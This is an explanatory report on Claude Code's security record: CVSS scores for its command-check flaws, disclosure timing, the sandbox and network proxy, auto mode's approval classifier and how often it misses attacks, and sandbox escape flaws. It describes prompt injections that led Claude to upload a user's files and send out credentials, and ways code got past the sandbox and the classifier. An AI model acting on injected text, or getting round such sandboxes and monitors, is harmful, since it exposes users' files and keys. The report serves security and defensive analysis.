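Public databases often show a second score, based on the older version 3.1 of CVSS. It has no separate question about attack requirements, and it allows only two answers about the user, "none" and "required". It does have a formula. For an attack that comes over a network, needs no account, faces no special obstacle and harms only one system, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for high harm, 0.22 for low and 0 for none.
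- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U, where U is 0.85 if no user has to take part and 0.62 if one does.
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, rates the `sed` flaw's impact as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, with no user interaction required. These ratings give an impact score of 5.87 and an exploitability score of 3.89, which add up to 9.76 and round up to 9.8. If the entry had said that user interaction was required, exploitability would be 2.84 and the total score 8.8, almost the same as Anthropic's 8.7. Nearly all of the difference between "high" and "critical" therefore comes from the user interaction rating.

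The same check works on the other flaws. In the table, the last column gives the simplest assumptions that produce the older score.

| Flaw | Anthropic (4.0) | Other databases (3.x) | Assumptions that fit the older score |
| :-- | --: | --: | :-- |
| CVE-2025-66032, word breaks | 8.7 | 9.8 | No user needed, high harm on all three counts |
| CVE-2025-58764, `rg` | 8.7 | 9.8 | The same |
| CVE-2025-64755, `sed` | 8.7 | 9.8 | The same |
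| CVE-2026-25722, change of folder | 7.7 | 9.1 | No user needed, high harm on two counts |
| CVE-2026-24053, zsh | 7.7 | 6.5 | User needed, high harm on one count |
| CVE-2025-55284, allowlist | 7.1 | 7.5 | No user needed, high harm on one count |
| CVE-2025-59829, first deny-rule flaw | 2.3 | 6.5 | User needed, high harm on one count |
| CVE-2026-25724, second deny-rule flaw | 2.3 | 7.5 | No user needed, high harm on one count |

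The figure for `rg` comes from *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE also lists the 9.1 for the change of folder. The older scores are usually, but not always, higher. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* gives the zsh flaw 6.5, more than a point below Anthropic's figure. The scorer may have counted only the unapproved writing of files.

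Both "required" and "none" can be justified as the rating for user interaction. When a developer is at the keyboard, somebody has to start the session and give it a task that leads it to the stranger's text, so "required" fits. An agent that runs on a schedule and reads incoming bug reports needs nobody, so "none" fits better. The scorers weren't consistent. The two deny-rule flaws have almost the same description, but the 6.5 fits a scorer who thought a user had to take part, and the 7.5 fits one who didn't.

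The widest gap, between 2.3 and 7.5, also depends on how much a denied file matters. Anthropic rated the harm to confidentiality as low, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59829* rates it as high for the first deny-rule flaw. The higher rating is easier to defend, because people write deny rules for the files they most want to protect. But the attack required an existing link to such a file, which the older scores don't take into account. So 2.3 probably understates the harm, and 7.5 probably overstates how easily an attacker could have caused it.

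Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, had a similar disagreement with NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, over a different Claude Code flaw. The flaw left the agent's replies in a temporary file that other users of the machine could read. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* rates it 6.8, while NIST rates it 6.1. Red Hat scored it higher because the replies might contain access keys, credentials and code. A scorer will rate such a leak lower if they think of an agent's output as chat rather than as a record of everything the agent has read.

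### What the scores leave out

Neither version of CVSS measures how likely the model is to follow injected text. Anthropic and the outside scorers all rated the attacks as easy, since a flaw in ordinary program code works every time the right command reaches it. But the model first has to propose that command, and it may ignore the injected text. The chance that it follows the text varies with the model and the wording. Because the scores leave out this chance, they overstate the risk to any one session.

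CVSS scores can also understate the risk, because they describe a single attack and leave out the number of opportunities for it. An attacker normally has to bring hostile input to a program, but a coding agent collects text from strangers dozens of times in a session as part of its job. One planted paragraph can reach every developer whose agent reads the page.

All twelve vectors also list harm to other systems as "none". A developer's machine usually holds keys to code repositories and cloud accounts, so an attacker who steals those keys can do damage elsewhere. Scorers generally, and reasonably, treat that as a second attack, but for many victims it would be the more damaging part.

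CVSS lets an organisation adapt a score to its own situation. A company that runs agents unattended can change the user interaction metric to "none", and one whose developers hold production keys can give confidentiality more weight. Few readers of an advisory do this, so most see only the published score.

### The order of the fixes and the order of the notices

Anthropic published advisories about `echo` in August 2025, `rg` in September and `sed` in November. It did not disclose until 3 December that the check had misread word breaks and short options, a more basic fault that could affect many commands. Judging by this order, Anthropic seems to have spent the autumn fixing the check for one program at a time while the basic fault stayed open.

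In version order, however, Anthropic fixed the basic fault in 1.0.93, before `rg` in 1.0.105 and `sed` in 2.0.31. The parsing flaws it fixed later all involve a particular program, a combination of commands or a particular shell. This is weak evidence that the check was improving and that researchers had to look for more specific cases, though Anthropic hasn't published the exact cause of the later errors.

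Version 1.0.93 was out at least twelve weeks before Anthropic published that advisory and told the public what the version repaired. MITRE's *Claude Code rg command had Command Injection* (2025) shows that the later version 1.0.105 had reached automatic updaters by 10 September. MITRE dates the CVE number to 21 November, twelve days before publication, so most of the delay came before anyone reserved a number.

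The publication dates in February 2026 are also misleading. Five command-check advisories appeared within four days, but their fixes span versions 2.0.55 to 2.1.7. At least two of those fixes, for piped `sed` and the change of folder, were already more than two weeks old. Anthropic published the WebFetch flaw in the same week, four months after the fix had reached users in version 1.0.111, which they had by 3 October 2025. The year in a CVE number can mislead too, since Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24052, in 2025.

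A vendor that delays an advisory until most users have the fix leaves attackers fewer targets, because attackers can use the advisory to find the flaw. For example, the allowlist flaw was fixed in early June 2025, and its public record appeared ten weeks later. The delay is worse for people who update by hand, because they have no particular reason to hurry until the advisory appears. In November 2025, a user still on version 1.0.90 could have read about the `rg` and `sed` flaws but not about the misreading of word breaks, which also affected that version.

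### How a fix reaches a machine

Claude Code normally updates itself when the user starts it, so most of the advisories require action only from people who update by hand.

Anthropic forcibly retired every version before 1.0.24, including all those affected by three of the twelve flaws: the folder comparison, the allowlist and `echo`. Nobody could still have been running an affected version when Anthropic published those three advisories in August 2025. The cutoff probably has nothing to do with the command check, because 1.0.24 was also the first version of the VS Code extension safe from a different flaw, CVE-2025-52882. That flaw, listed on stack.watch, let a hostile web page connect to Claude Code's extensions for code editors, and Anthropic patched it on 13 June 2025.

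The other nine flaws came after that cut-off, so protection from them depends on each user updating. Some people turn off automatic updates because an update can bring unwelcome changes as well as fixes. In *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, Olaf Alders (2026) objects to version 2.1.198, in which the agent gave users 60 seconds to answer a question before carrying on without them. Alders explains how to turn off automatic updates and warns that doing so also stops plugin updates.

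Users can also be on a slower release channel without having turned anything off. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a label called `stable` points to one chosen version of Claude Code. On 3 October 2026, Windows Forum relayed a MIXED Reality News report that `stable` still pointed to 2.1.285, while the repair to the safeguard against destructive deletions was in 2.1.288. Anyone who installed the stable version that day got a copy without the repair.

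The stable label's three-version lag may have amounted to only a few days, since the newest release went from 2.1.288 to 2.1.335 between early October and early December 2026, or about five version numbers a week. A slower channel protects users from new bugs but also delays every security fix, which the name `stable` doesn't indicate.

A high version number also doesn't prove that a copy came from Anthropic. On 29 October 2026, the maker of the code editor Cursor found a malicious package in its extension marketplace disguised as version 2.1.313 of Claude Code's extension. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected.

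### Who found the flaws, and whether anyone used them

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. As of late 2026, it included no Claude Code flaws, though three had publicly available exploits, according to RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*.

In its assessments of CVE records, CISA found no sign of exploitation for at least nine of the command-check flaws. For the misreading of word breaks, it noted on the day of publication that a proof of concept existed (a working demonstration, not an attack on a victim). By then the fix was at least twelve weeks old. CISA judged that attackers could automate attacks on the `rg` and `sed` flaws but not on the `echo` flaw, although Anthropic describes the `rg` and `echo` flaws in nearly identical terms. CISA made these assessments within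 four days of publication.

Shodan's entry for the zsh flaw includes an EPSS score, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The score is 0.5 per cent, higher than the scores of about 38 per cent of all rated flaws. However, such systems might detect little of an attack through prompt injection, because a command that Claude Code wrongly approved looks to the operating system like any other command the developer ran.

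Outside researchers reported at least nine of the twelve flaws. Elad Beber found the folder-comparison and `echo` flaws, and the researcher behind Embrace The Red found the allowlist flaw. The advisories that GitLab reproduces credit RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security for the word-break flaw, NVIDIA's team for the `rg` flaw, Adam Chester of SpecterOps for the `sed` flaw, and the HackerOne users vinai, alexbernier and ofirh for the `find` flaw and the two deny-rule flaws.

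### These flaws among all Claude Code records

RadicalNotion.AI, using the CVE Program's data, counts 34 CVE records for Claude Code since 2025. The twelve in the command check are just over a third of these and have an average score of 7.1, the same as the average for all scored records.

An earlier list from stack.watch, from June 2026, has 29 records and shows where the others fall.

| Part of the software | Records |
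| :-- | --: |
| Command check | 12 |
| Trust in a project folder | 7 |
| Commands that Claude Code builds for its own use | 3 |
| Sandbox | 2 |
| Claude Desktop app | 2 |
| WebFetch's trusted addresses | 1 |
| Extensions for code editors | 1 |
| Shared settings on Windows | 1 |

The folder-trust flaws are a separate group, because most of them involved neither the model nor the command check. When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the contents, and nothing in the project should take effect until they answer. In several of these flaws, Claude Code ran a program at startup, such as a package manager or git, that picked up code or settings from the project before the user had answered. In another, a project's settings file could redirect the session's first requests, including the user's Anthropic access key, to an attacker's server. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7*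 (2026) covers a high-severity flaw in which a project could set a permissive mode that skipped the question. These attacks need no prompt injection, only a user who opens a hostile project. Anthropic fixed the seven flaws between versions 1.0.39 and 2.1.84, but similar ones have appeared since. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes a class of flaw that Manifold Security disclosed on 1 September 2026, in which git settings inside a project folder could make Claude Code and six other agents run a program at startup. Users are exposed if they open a project that arrives as a zip file or shared folder, but not if they copy it with `git clone`.

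The later records continue the trend away from flaws in the command check. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) concerns the sandbox, CVE-2026-46406 concerns the temporary-file flaw that Red Hat scored, and CVE-2026-54316 concerns WebFetch's trust in a whole website. stack.watch's list has no command-check flaw newer than 6 February 2026.

Anthropic was still repairing the check in August 2026. According to the release notes for version 2.1.251, the check had been approving some commands that set shell variables to arithmetic expressions, and these commands now need approval. The entry has no CVE number, and neither do the entries for the October and November fixes, such as the wider path checks for `cp` and `mv`.

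Some flaws have no CVE number, so a count of CVE records undercounts them. GitLab lists a code-injection flaw that has an advisory but no CVE number; it scored 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and was fixed in version 1.0.87. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic found and fixed a sandbox flaw before outside researchers reported it, and did not give it a CVE number or mention it in the release notes. If Anthropic usually handles its own discoveries this way, the number of CVE records depends mostly on how hard outside researchers have looked for flaws.

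A CVE number can also be published long after the fix. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) reported CVE-2026-88968 on 12 November, more than two months after the release that fixed it. The August notes for that release probably describe the same flaw in an entry on symbolic links, which has no CVE number.

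## How does the sandbox limit commands, and why did Anthropic add it?

All twelve fixes improved how Claude Code judges a command before running it. In October 2025, Anthropic added the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach while it runs. If the command check wrongly approves a sandboxed command, those limits still apply.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced the sandbox, Anthropic argued that constant approval requests slow developers down and can cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It also wanted to prevent an agent from altering system files or leaking private data even if a successful prompt injection had it following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says the first signs of fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

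None of these explanations connects the sandbox to the advisories. Five of the twelve were already public when Anthropic announced the sandbox, so the company's engineers may well have had them in mind, but no source says so. The May 2026 article discusses vulnerability reports, but under a separate heading, and those reports involve code that ran before the user had trusted a folder.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own internal use, but it hasn't said how many people or what kinds of work this covers. The figure measures interruptions, not mistakes or attacks. A large fall was almost certain, because Claude Code can stop asking about most commands once the sandbox contains them.

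The evidence for approval fatigue has improved since the launch. Anthropic's usage data first showed an approval rate of about 93 per cent, the rate Chen and Lin cite. By August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent and reported that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. So users do reject some requests, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

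Anthropic paid for a controlled study that tests attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

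Many users had also turned the prompts off altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, and almost half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash. Many of those rules covered a whole interpreter such as `python`, which can run almost anything.

### What a sandboxed command can reach

Anthropic built the sandbox on Seatbelt, a part of macOS, and on Bubblewrap, a free Linux program that runs other programs with restricted access. A sandboxed command runs like this:

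1. Claude Code combines the sandbox settings with the paths and web domains in the user's permission rules.
2. It starts the command under Seatbelt or Bubblewrap with the resulting limits.
3. Every process that the command starts inherits the limits. If `npm test` starts a test runner, and the runner starts a browser, all three have the same access.
4. When one of these processes tries to open a file, the operating system allows or refuses it. A refused program gets an ordinary error, such as "Operation not permitted".
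5. Claude Code passes the error to the model, which can change its approach or propose running the command outside the sandbox.

The default limits on files are much stricter for writing than for reading.

| Location | Read | Write |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The working directories and a temporary folder for sandboxed commands | Yes | Yes, apart from the protected files below |
| Claude Code's settings and hooks, git's hooks, and shell startup files in the working directory | Yes | No |
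| The rest of the computer | Yes, apart from certain denied folders | No |

The protected files in the second row resemble the command check's protected paths, but a user can approve a write to a protected path when Claude Code prompts for permission. The sandbox blocks a running command from writing to a protected file, and Anthropic offers no way to exempt a single file.

Sandboxed commands' broad read access includes files that hold passwords and access keys. Anthropic supplies no list of such files, so users have to name the ones to protect. They can block a key or mask it. If they mask it, sandboxed commands get a placeholder, and the real key replaces it only in requests to approved sites, after those requests have left the sandbox. On a Mac, masking works for keys in environment variables, but the sandbox blocks masked files entirely.

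### The network proxy

A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that don't reach outside the sandbox. On macOS, Seatbelt normally blocks every connection except one to a proxy, a program that forwards requests for other programs. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and sets the standard environment variables that tell programs such as `curl` and `npm` to use it.

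The proxy compares the host name in each request with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command tries to contact a new host, and the user can allow that host for the session or permanently. Claude Code saves permanent approval as a WebFetch allow rule. If a user has already allowed WebFetch to read a site, every sandboxed command can contact that site too.

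Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host. `ping` can't reach the network either. According to Anthropic, the proxy looks up a name's numeric address only after confirming that the name is on the allowed list, which is designed to close the name-lookup channel in CVE-2025-55284.

Anthropic documents two weaknesses in the proxy. First, it decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name that the program supplies, and by default it doesn't read encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach hosts that nobody approved. Second, approving a site allows everything that can be done there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a similar list of approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file in a user's folder contained an attacker's access key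 and hidden instructions, which led Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. A second proxy now rejects any key other than the session's own.

### Why files and network both need limits

Anthropic says the sandbox must limit both file and network access to work. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read a private key and send it to a stranger. Without file limits, it could change a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, and reach the network that way.

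Since version 2.1.216, users have been able to switch off the file limits while keeping the network limits. The documentation warns that a sandboxed command could then rewrite Claude Code's own settings and widen its access on the next run. Anthropic lets users and administrators make this change, but not through a project's settings file, because a stranger may have written that file.

An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 shows how the two limits support each other. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also asked it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped it, because the instruction came from the user and a model that checks actions against the user's wishes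 had no reason to refuse.

In this attack, the default sandbox would have let a command read the credentials, because it allows reading by default, but its proxy would have held the connection to an unknown host. In Manual mode, Claude Code would then have asked the employee who had just pasted the prompt whether to allow the connection, and the employee would at least have seen an unfamiliar address. The `strictAllowlist` setting removes this dependence on the user by refusing every host that isn't on the list.

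### One test command under both controls

Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to run the tests for her project in `/home/ana/app`, and the model proposes `npm test`. The test script writes a report, adds a line to a log in Ana's home folder and downloads a sample file.

The command check examines only the text `npm test`. If Ana has a rule that allows it, the command runs with all her rights. Otherwise, Claude Code asks her, but the prompt shows only the same two words. The sandbox instead limits what the script can do when it runs.

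| What the script does | Command check, with a rule that allows `npm test` | Sandbox, with default settings |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Writes a report to `/home/ana/app/coverage` | Runs | Runs |
| Adds a line to `/home/ana/test-log.txt` | Runs | The operating system refuses the write |
| Downloads a sample from `example.com` | Runs | The proxy waits for a decision about the host |

The result in the last column would be the same if the script were in Python, or if a long line of shell code replaced `npm`. The sandbox doesn't have to split the line into words, recognise a redirection sign or follow a `cd`, because the shell has done all of that before a program opens a file, and the operating system receives the final path. Several of the twelve flaws came from getting one of those steps wrong.

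The sandbox applies the same limits to Ana's harmless log, so the tests might fail unless she adds the log's folder to the sandbox's list of writable places. It also doesn't check whether actions within those limits are harmful, so a faulty script could delete the whole project without leaving the sandbox.

### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox is off by default. Users had to turn it on with the command `/sandbox` when it launched, and they still had to a year later. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands go through the usual approval steps unless the user picks "auto-allow" mode, in which most of them run without a prompt. The limits on files and network are the same in both modes.

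The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file tools and WebFetch follow the permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine to put all of these behind one boundary.

Some shell commands may also run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, nor does git over SSH on a Mac, so users can list commands that should run outside. Claude Code matches this list against the text of the command, so it can again misread a command. Most misses are safe because a command that doesn't match stays in the sandbox. So does a line that contains a `cd` or sends its output to a file. A list that is too broad is dangerous, though. If a listed program takes its instructions from a file in the project,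 Claude can write that file and then run the program without the sandbox's limits.

Claude can also propose rerunning a command outside the sandbox after the sandbox has blocked it. In Manual and `acceptEdits` modes the user decides, in auto mode the classifier decides, `dontAsk` mode refuses, and `bypassPermissions` mode runs the command without asking. But an allow rule that matches the command approves the second attempt too. In Ana's case, the operating system would refuse the write to the log, Claude might retry `npm test` outside the sandbox, and her old rule would approve the retry without a prompt, so all three of the script's actions would go ahead. She can prevent such retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

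Anthropic acknowledges that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can get it to make an exception. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception.

The sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the newer version of the Linux environment that Microsoft offers inside Windows. Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox on Windows itself and on any system where the sandbox can't start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing or because recent versions of Ubuntu block a feature that Bubblewrap needs. An earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, mentions a warning when the sandbox can't start, but a user who misses it may believe the limits are on. A company that depends on the sandbox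 can set `failIfUnavailable`, which stops Claude Code from starting without it.

### Auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic presented auto mode, a second way to reduce approval fatigue. A classifier decides whether to approve actions in the user's place, and the mode needs little setup. By contrast, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

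The classifier doesn't review edits to project files, read-only commands, or commands that match a narrow allow rule. It reviews most other actions, including the remaining shell commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the contents of files and web pages so that injected text can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans those contents and warns Claude about anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, whereas the command check judges each part separately. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending private data to outside addresses, deploying software to customers and overwriting shared git history.

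Review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first blocks an action. It reasons through the case and can overrule the first stage's decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
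| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more harmful actions. The 17 per cent figure is the closest to real use but also the least certain, because a single action out of 52 changes it by about two points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every command carefully.

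Few people review that carefully, according to the study with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so a typical person reviewing the commands it allowed would have caught very few more. Anthropic made auto mode the default after this study. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide that checked version 2.1.322 in November, lists exceptions. Sessions run from a script start in Manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

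### Independent tests of auto mode

The results of outside tests depend heavily on the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. By the researchers' own judgement of what the user had authorised, auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because 36.8 per cent of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. When a command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

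Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they chose ambiguous cases on purpose and Anthropic used actions from real sessions. They also tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly with the help of Apollo Research, a British safety organisation. Apollo's artificial attacks got past the classifier 12 per cent of the time before the changes and 7 per cent afterwards.

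The published results on prompt injection conflict. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through text it read, and none succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models with no classifier at all, so the test shows mainly that the models resisted these particular attacks, which the firm had developed against an older model. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), by the researcher who had reported the name-lookup flaw, describes an attack on one of the tested models in auto mode that succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but pointed to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it had allowed and asked for more outside confirmation.

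### A probable answer and a fixed limit

Even a classifier that rarely misses an attack becomes more likely to miss one as attempts accumulate. If it misses a share *m* of attacks, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At the 5.7 per cent miss rate from Anthropic's artificial attacks, that chance is 16 per cent after three attempts and 51 per cent after twelve. Real attempts aren't independent, and auto mode returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But a planted paragraph can reach many sessions, each with its own count of blocks. Repeated attempts also make attacks on the models themselves more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after a hundred attempts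 that adapted to its responses.

The sandbox applies the same limits on every attempt, unless the software that enforces it has a flaw or somebody grants an exception, but it can't assess intent. If the user has approved the site that hosts the project's code, the sandbox can't distinguish an ordinary update from one that wipes out a colleague's work, because both use the same connection. The classifier can distinguish them, and it can follow an instruction such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule if the restriction has to hold.

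Since version 2.1.271, when the sandbox is on in auto mode, Claude lists any hosts a command needs that aren't already allowed, and the classifier reviews the list with the command. If the classifier approves, the proxy lets that command alone reach those hosts and refuses any others without another classifier review.

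## What flaws have been found in the sandbox?

Anthropic fixed at least six flaws in the sandbox between November 2025 and August 2026. Four let code get past the file limits, and two let it get past the network limits. The table lists the flaws by fix date, with their CVSS 4.0 scores.

| Flaw | What failed | Score | Fixed in | Public notice |
| :-- | :-- | --: | :-- | :-- |
| CVE-2025-66479 | Applied no network limit when the list of allowed domains was empty | 1.8 | 2.0.55 | Advisory for the sandbox library only, December 2025 |
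| CVE-2026-25725 | Left a settings file unprotected if it did not exist yet | 7.7 | 2.1.2 | Advisory, February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-39861 | Followed links that sandboxed code had made | 7.7 | 2.1.64 | Advisory, April 2026 |
| No CVE number | Misread host names in the network proxy | None | 2.1.88 | No advisory |
| CVE-2026-55607 | Confused git's folders on macOS | 7.7 | 2.1.163 | Advisory, June 2026 |
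| CVE-2026-88968 | Let sandboxed code redirect a file edit on macOS | Probably 7.7 | 2.1.251 | CVE number, November 2026 |

### A settings file that did not exist yet

MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a flaw in how the sandbox protected Claude Code's settings on Linux. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code made `.claude/settings.local.json` read-only but left `.claude/settings.json` unprotected if the file was missing when the session started. Its folder was writable, so malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook that would run outside the sandbox when the user restarted Claude Code.

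Bubblewrap protects a file by placing a read-only view over it, so a missing file is easy to overlook because there is nothing to cover. Seatbelt, on macOS, refuses writes by path, so it can protect a file that doesn't exist yet. This difference probably explains why only Bubblewrap appears in the record. Plenty of projects have no shared settings file, so many Linux users of the sandbox would have met the condition.

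### Writes that led out of the project

When the sandbox is on, sandboxed commands and Claude Code's own file tools can both write files, but the file tools run outside the sandbox. The next three file-related flaws to be fixed all involved both the commands and the tools.

In CVE-2026-39861, a sandboxed process could create a symbolic link in the project to a location outside it. Creating the link did not break the sandbox's limits, because it wrote nothing to that location. But if Claude Code later wrote to a path that went through the link, it wrote to the outside location without asking for permission. According to the description on stack.watch, neither the sandboxed command nor Claude Code could have written there on its own. MITRE dates the record to 21 April 2026.

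OSV lists two scores for this flaw, 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 10.0, the maximum, under CVSS 3.1. The 3.1 score rests on the same assumptions that gave the `sed` flaw 9.8, plus the assumption that the harm spreads from the flawed component to others. The 4.0 vector lists no harm to other systems. Either score can be defended, depending on what counts as the flawed component. If it is the sandbox, the harm spreads, because everything the sandbox was meant to protect lies outside it, whereas if it is Claude Code on a developer's machine, the harm stays on that machine.

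CVE-2026-55607 came from Claude Code's handling of worktrees, a git feature that keeps extra working copies of a repository in separate folders. An attacker could confuse git about which folder was which and overwrite files in the user's home folder, including one that zsh runs when it starts, so that code would run outside Seatbelt's limits. The attack required the user to clone a malicious repository containing injected instructions and run Claude Code on it. MITRE lists the affected versions as 2.1.38 up to the fix in 2.1.163. The flaw therefore arrived after Anthropic had repaired the settings file in 2.1.2, and a change to the worktree code probably introduced it.

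The newest of the six is CVE-2026-88968. According to rulestack, it affected versions below 2.1.251 and let code in the sandbox redirect one of Claude Code's edits to a file outside the workspace on macOS. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* is a finder's account of what is very probably the same flaw, though it gives no CVE number. The platform and effect match, and the timing fits. Security researchers at CodeAnt AI reported their flaw on 22 July 2026, after testing version 2.1.217. Anthropic rated it 7.7 two days later, and version 2.1.251 followed in August.

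In CodeAnt's tests, macOS blocked the sandboxed process from changing the outside file directly, and the permission rules blocked Claude Code's Edit tool from doing so. The file changed only when the sandboxed process influenced an edit that Claude Code had already approved, and the permission system recorded no refusal. The general cause was that Claude Code approved a path and then looked it up again to write, by which time the path could lead to a different file. Checking the path once more shortens that interval but doesn't remove it. Jha recommends that the program keep references to the folders it has checked instead of looking them up again by name.

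Jha writes that the flaw by itself changed files, and that code ran only if another program, such as a development server that reloads changed source files, picked up the altered file. The most exposed users had the sandbox on, approved edits automatically and worked on code from strangers.

### Two faults in the network limit

Anthropic publishes the sandbox's code as a separate library, `sandbox-runtime`, which other developers can use. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory held by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, reports that the library did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy had no allowed domains, which ought to be the strictest setting. According to SecurityWeek, the sandbox treated an instruction to block all outgoing traffic as "allow everything", and an update on 26 November 2025 fixed this. The code may have handled an empty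 list as if there were no list, a common programming mistake.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives this flaw a score of 1.8, lower than any command-check flaw. That seems low for a flaw that gave unrestricted network access to users who had asked for none. One possible reason for the score is that the flaw only removed a barrier against hostile code that was already running. CVSS is poorly suited to scoring that kind of failure. The advisory was for the library, not Claude Code, so a developer who followed only Claude Code's notices would have missed it.

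The other network flaw was in how the proxy matched host names. The researcher Aonan Guan, who reported it, found that the proxy could approve a name that matched a rule such as `*.google.com` and then connect to a different host. This happened because the matching code and the software that opened the connection treated different points as the end of the name. The misreadings of shell commands also involved two programs reading the same text differently.

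ThaiCERT reports that the flaw had existed since the network sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and that an attacker could have combined it with prompt injection to steal credentials and access tokens. Anthropic recorded the fix in the library's public repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Some reports give the fixed version as 2.1.90.

Automatic updates protected most users after the release, but not during the 162 days before it. A company that relied on its list of domains in that period might want to search its records for unexpected connections, but without a notice it would not know to do so. The fix was also visible in the repository four days before users could install it, so an attacker who followed the code could have learned of the flaw before affected users did.

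### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

In most of these cases, the operating system did what Claude Code had told it to do. The damage came from a trusted program outside the sandbox that acted on something supplied from inside it. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that is misled into using its greater rights on behalf of a less privileged party.

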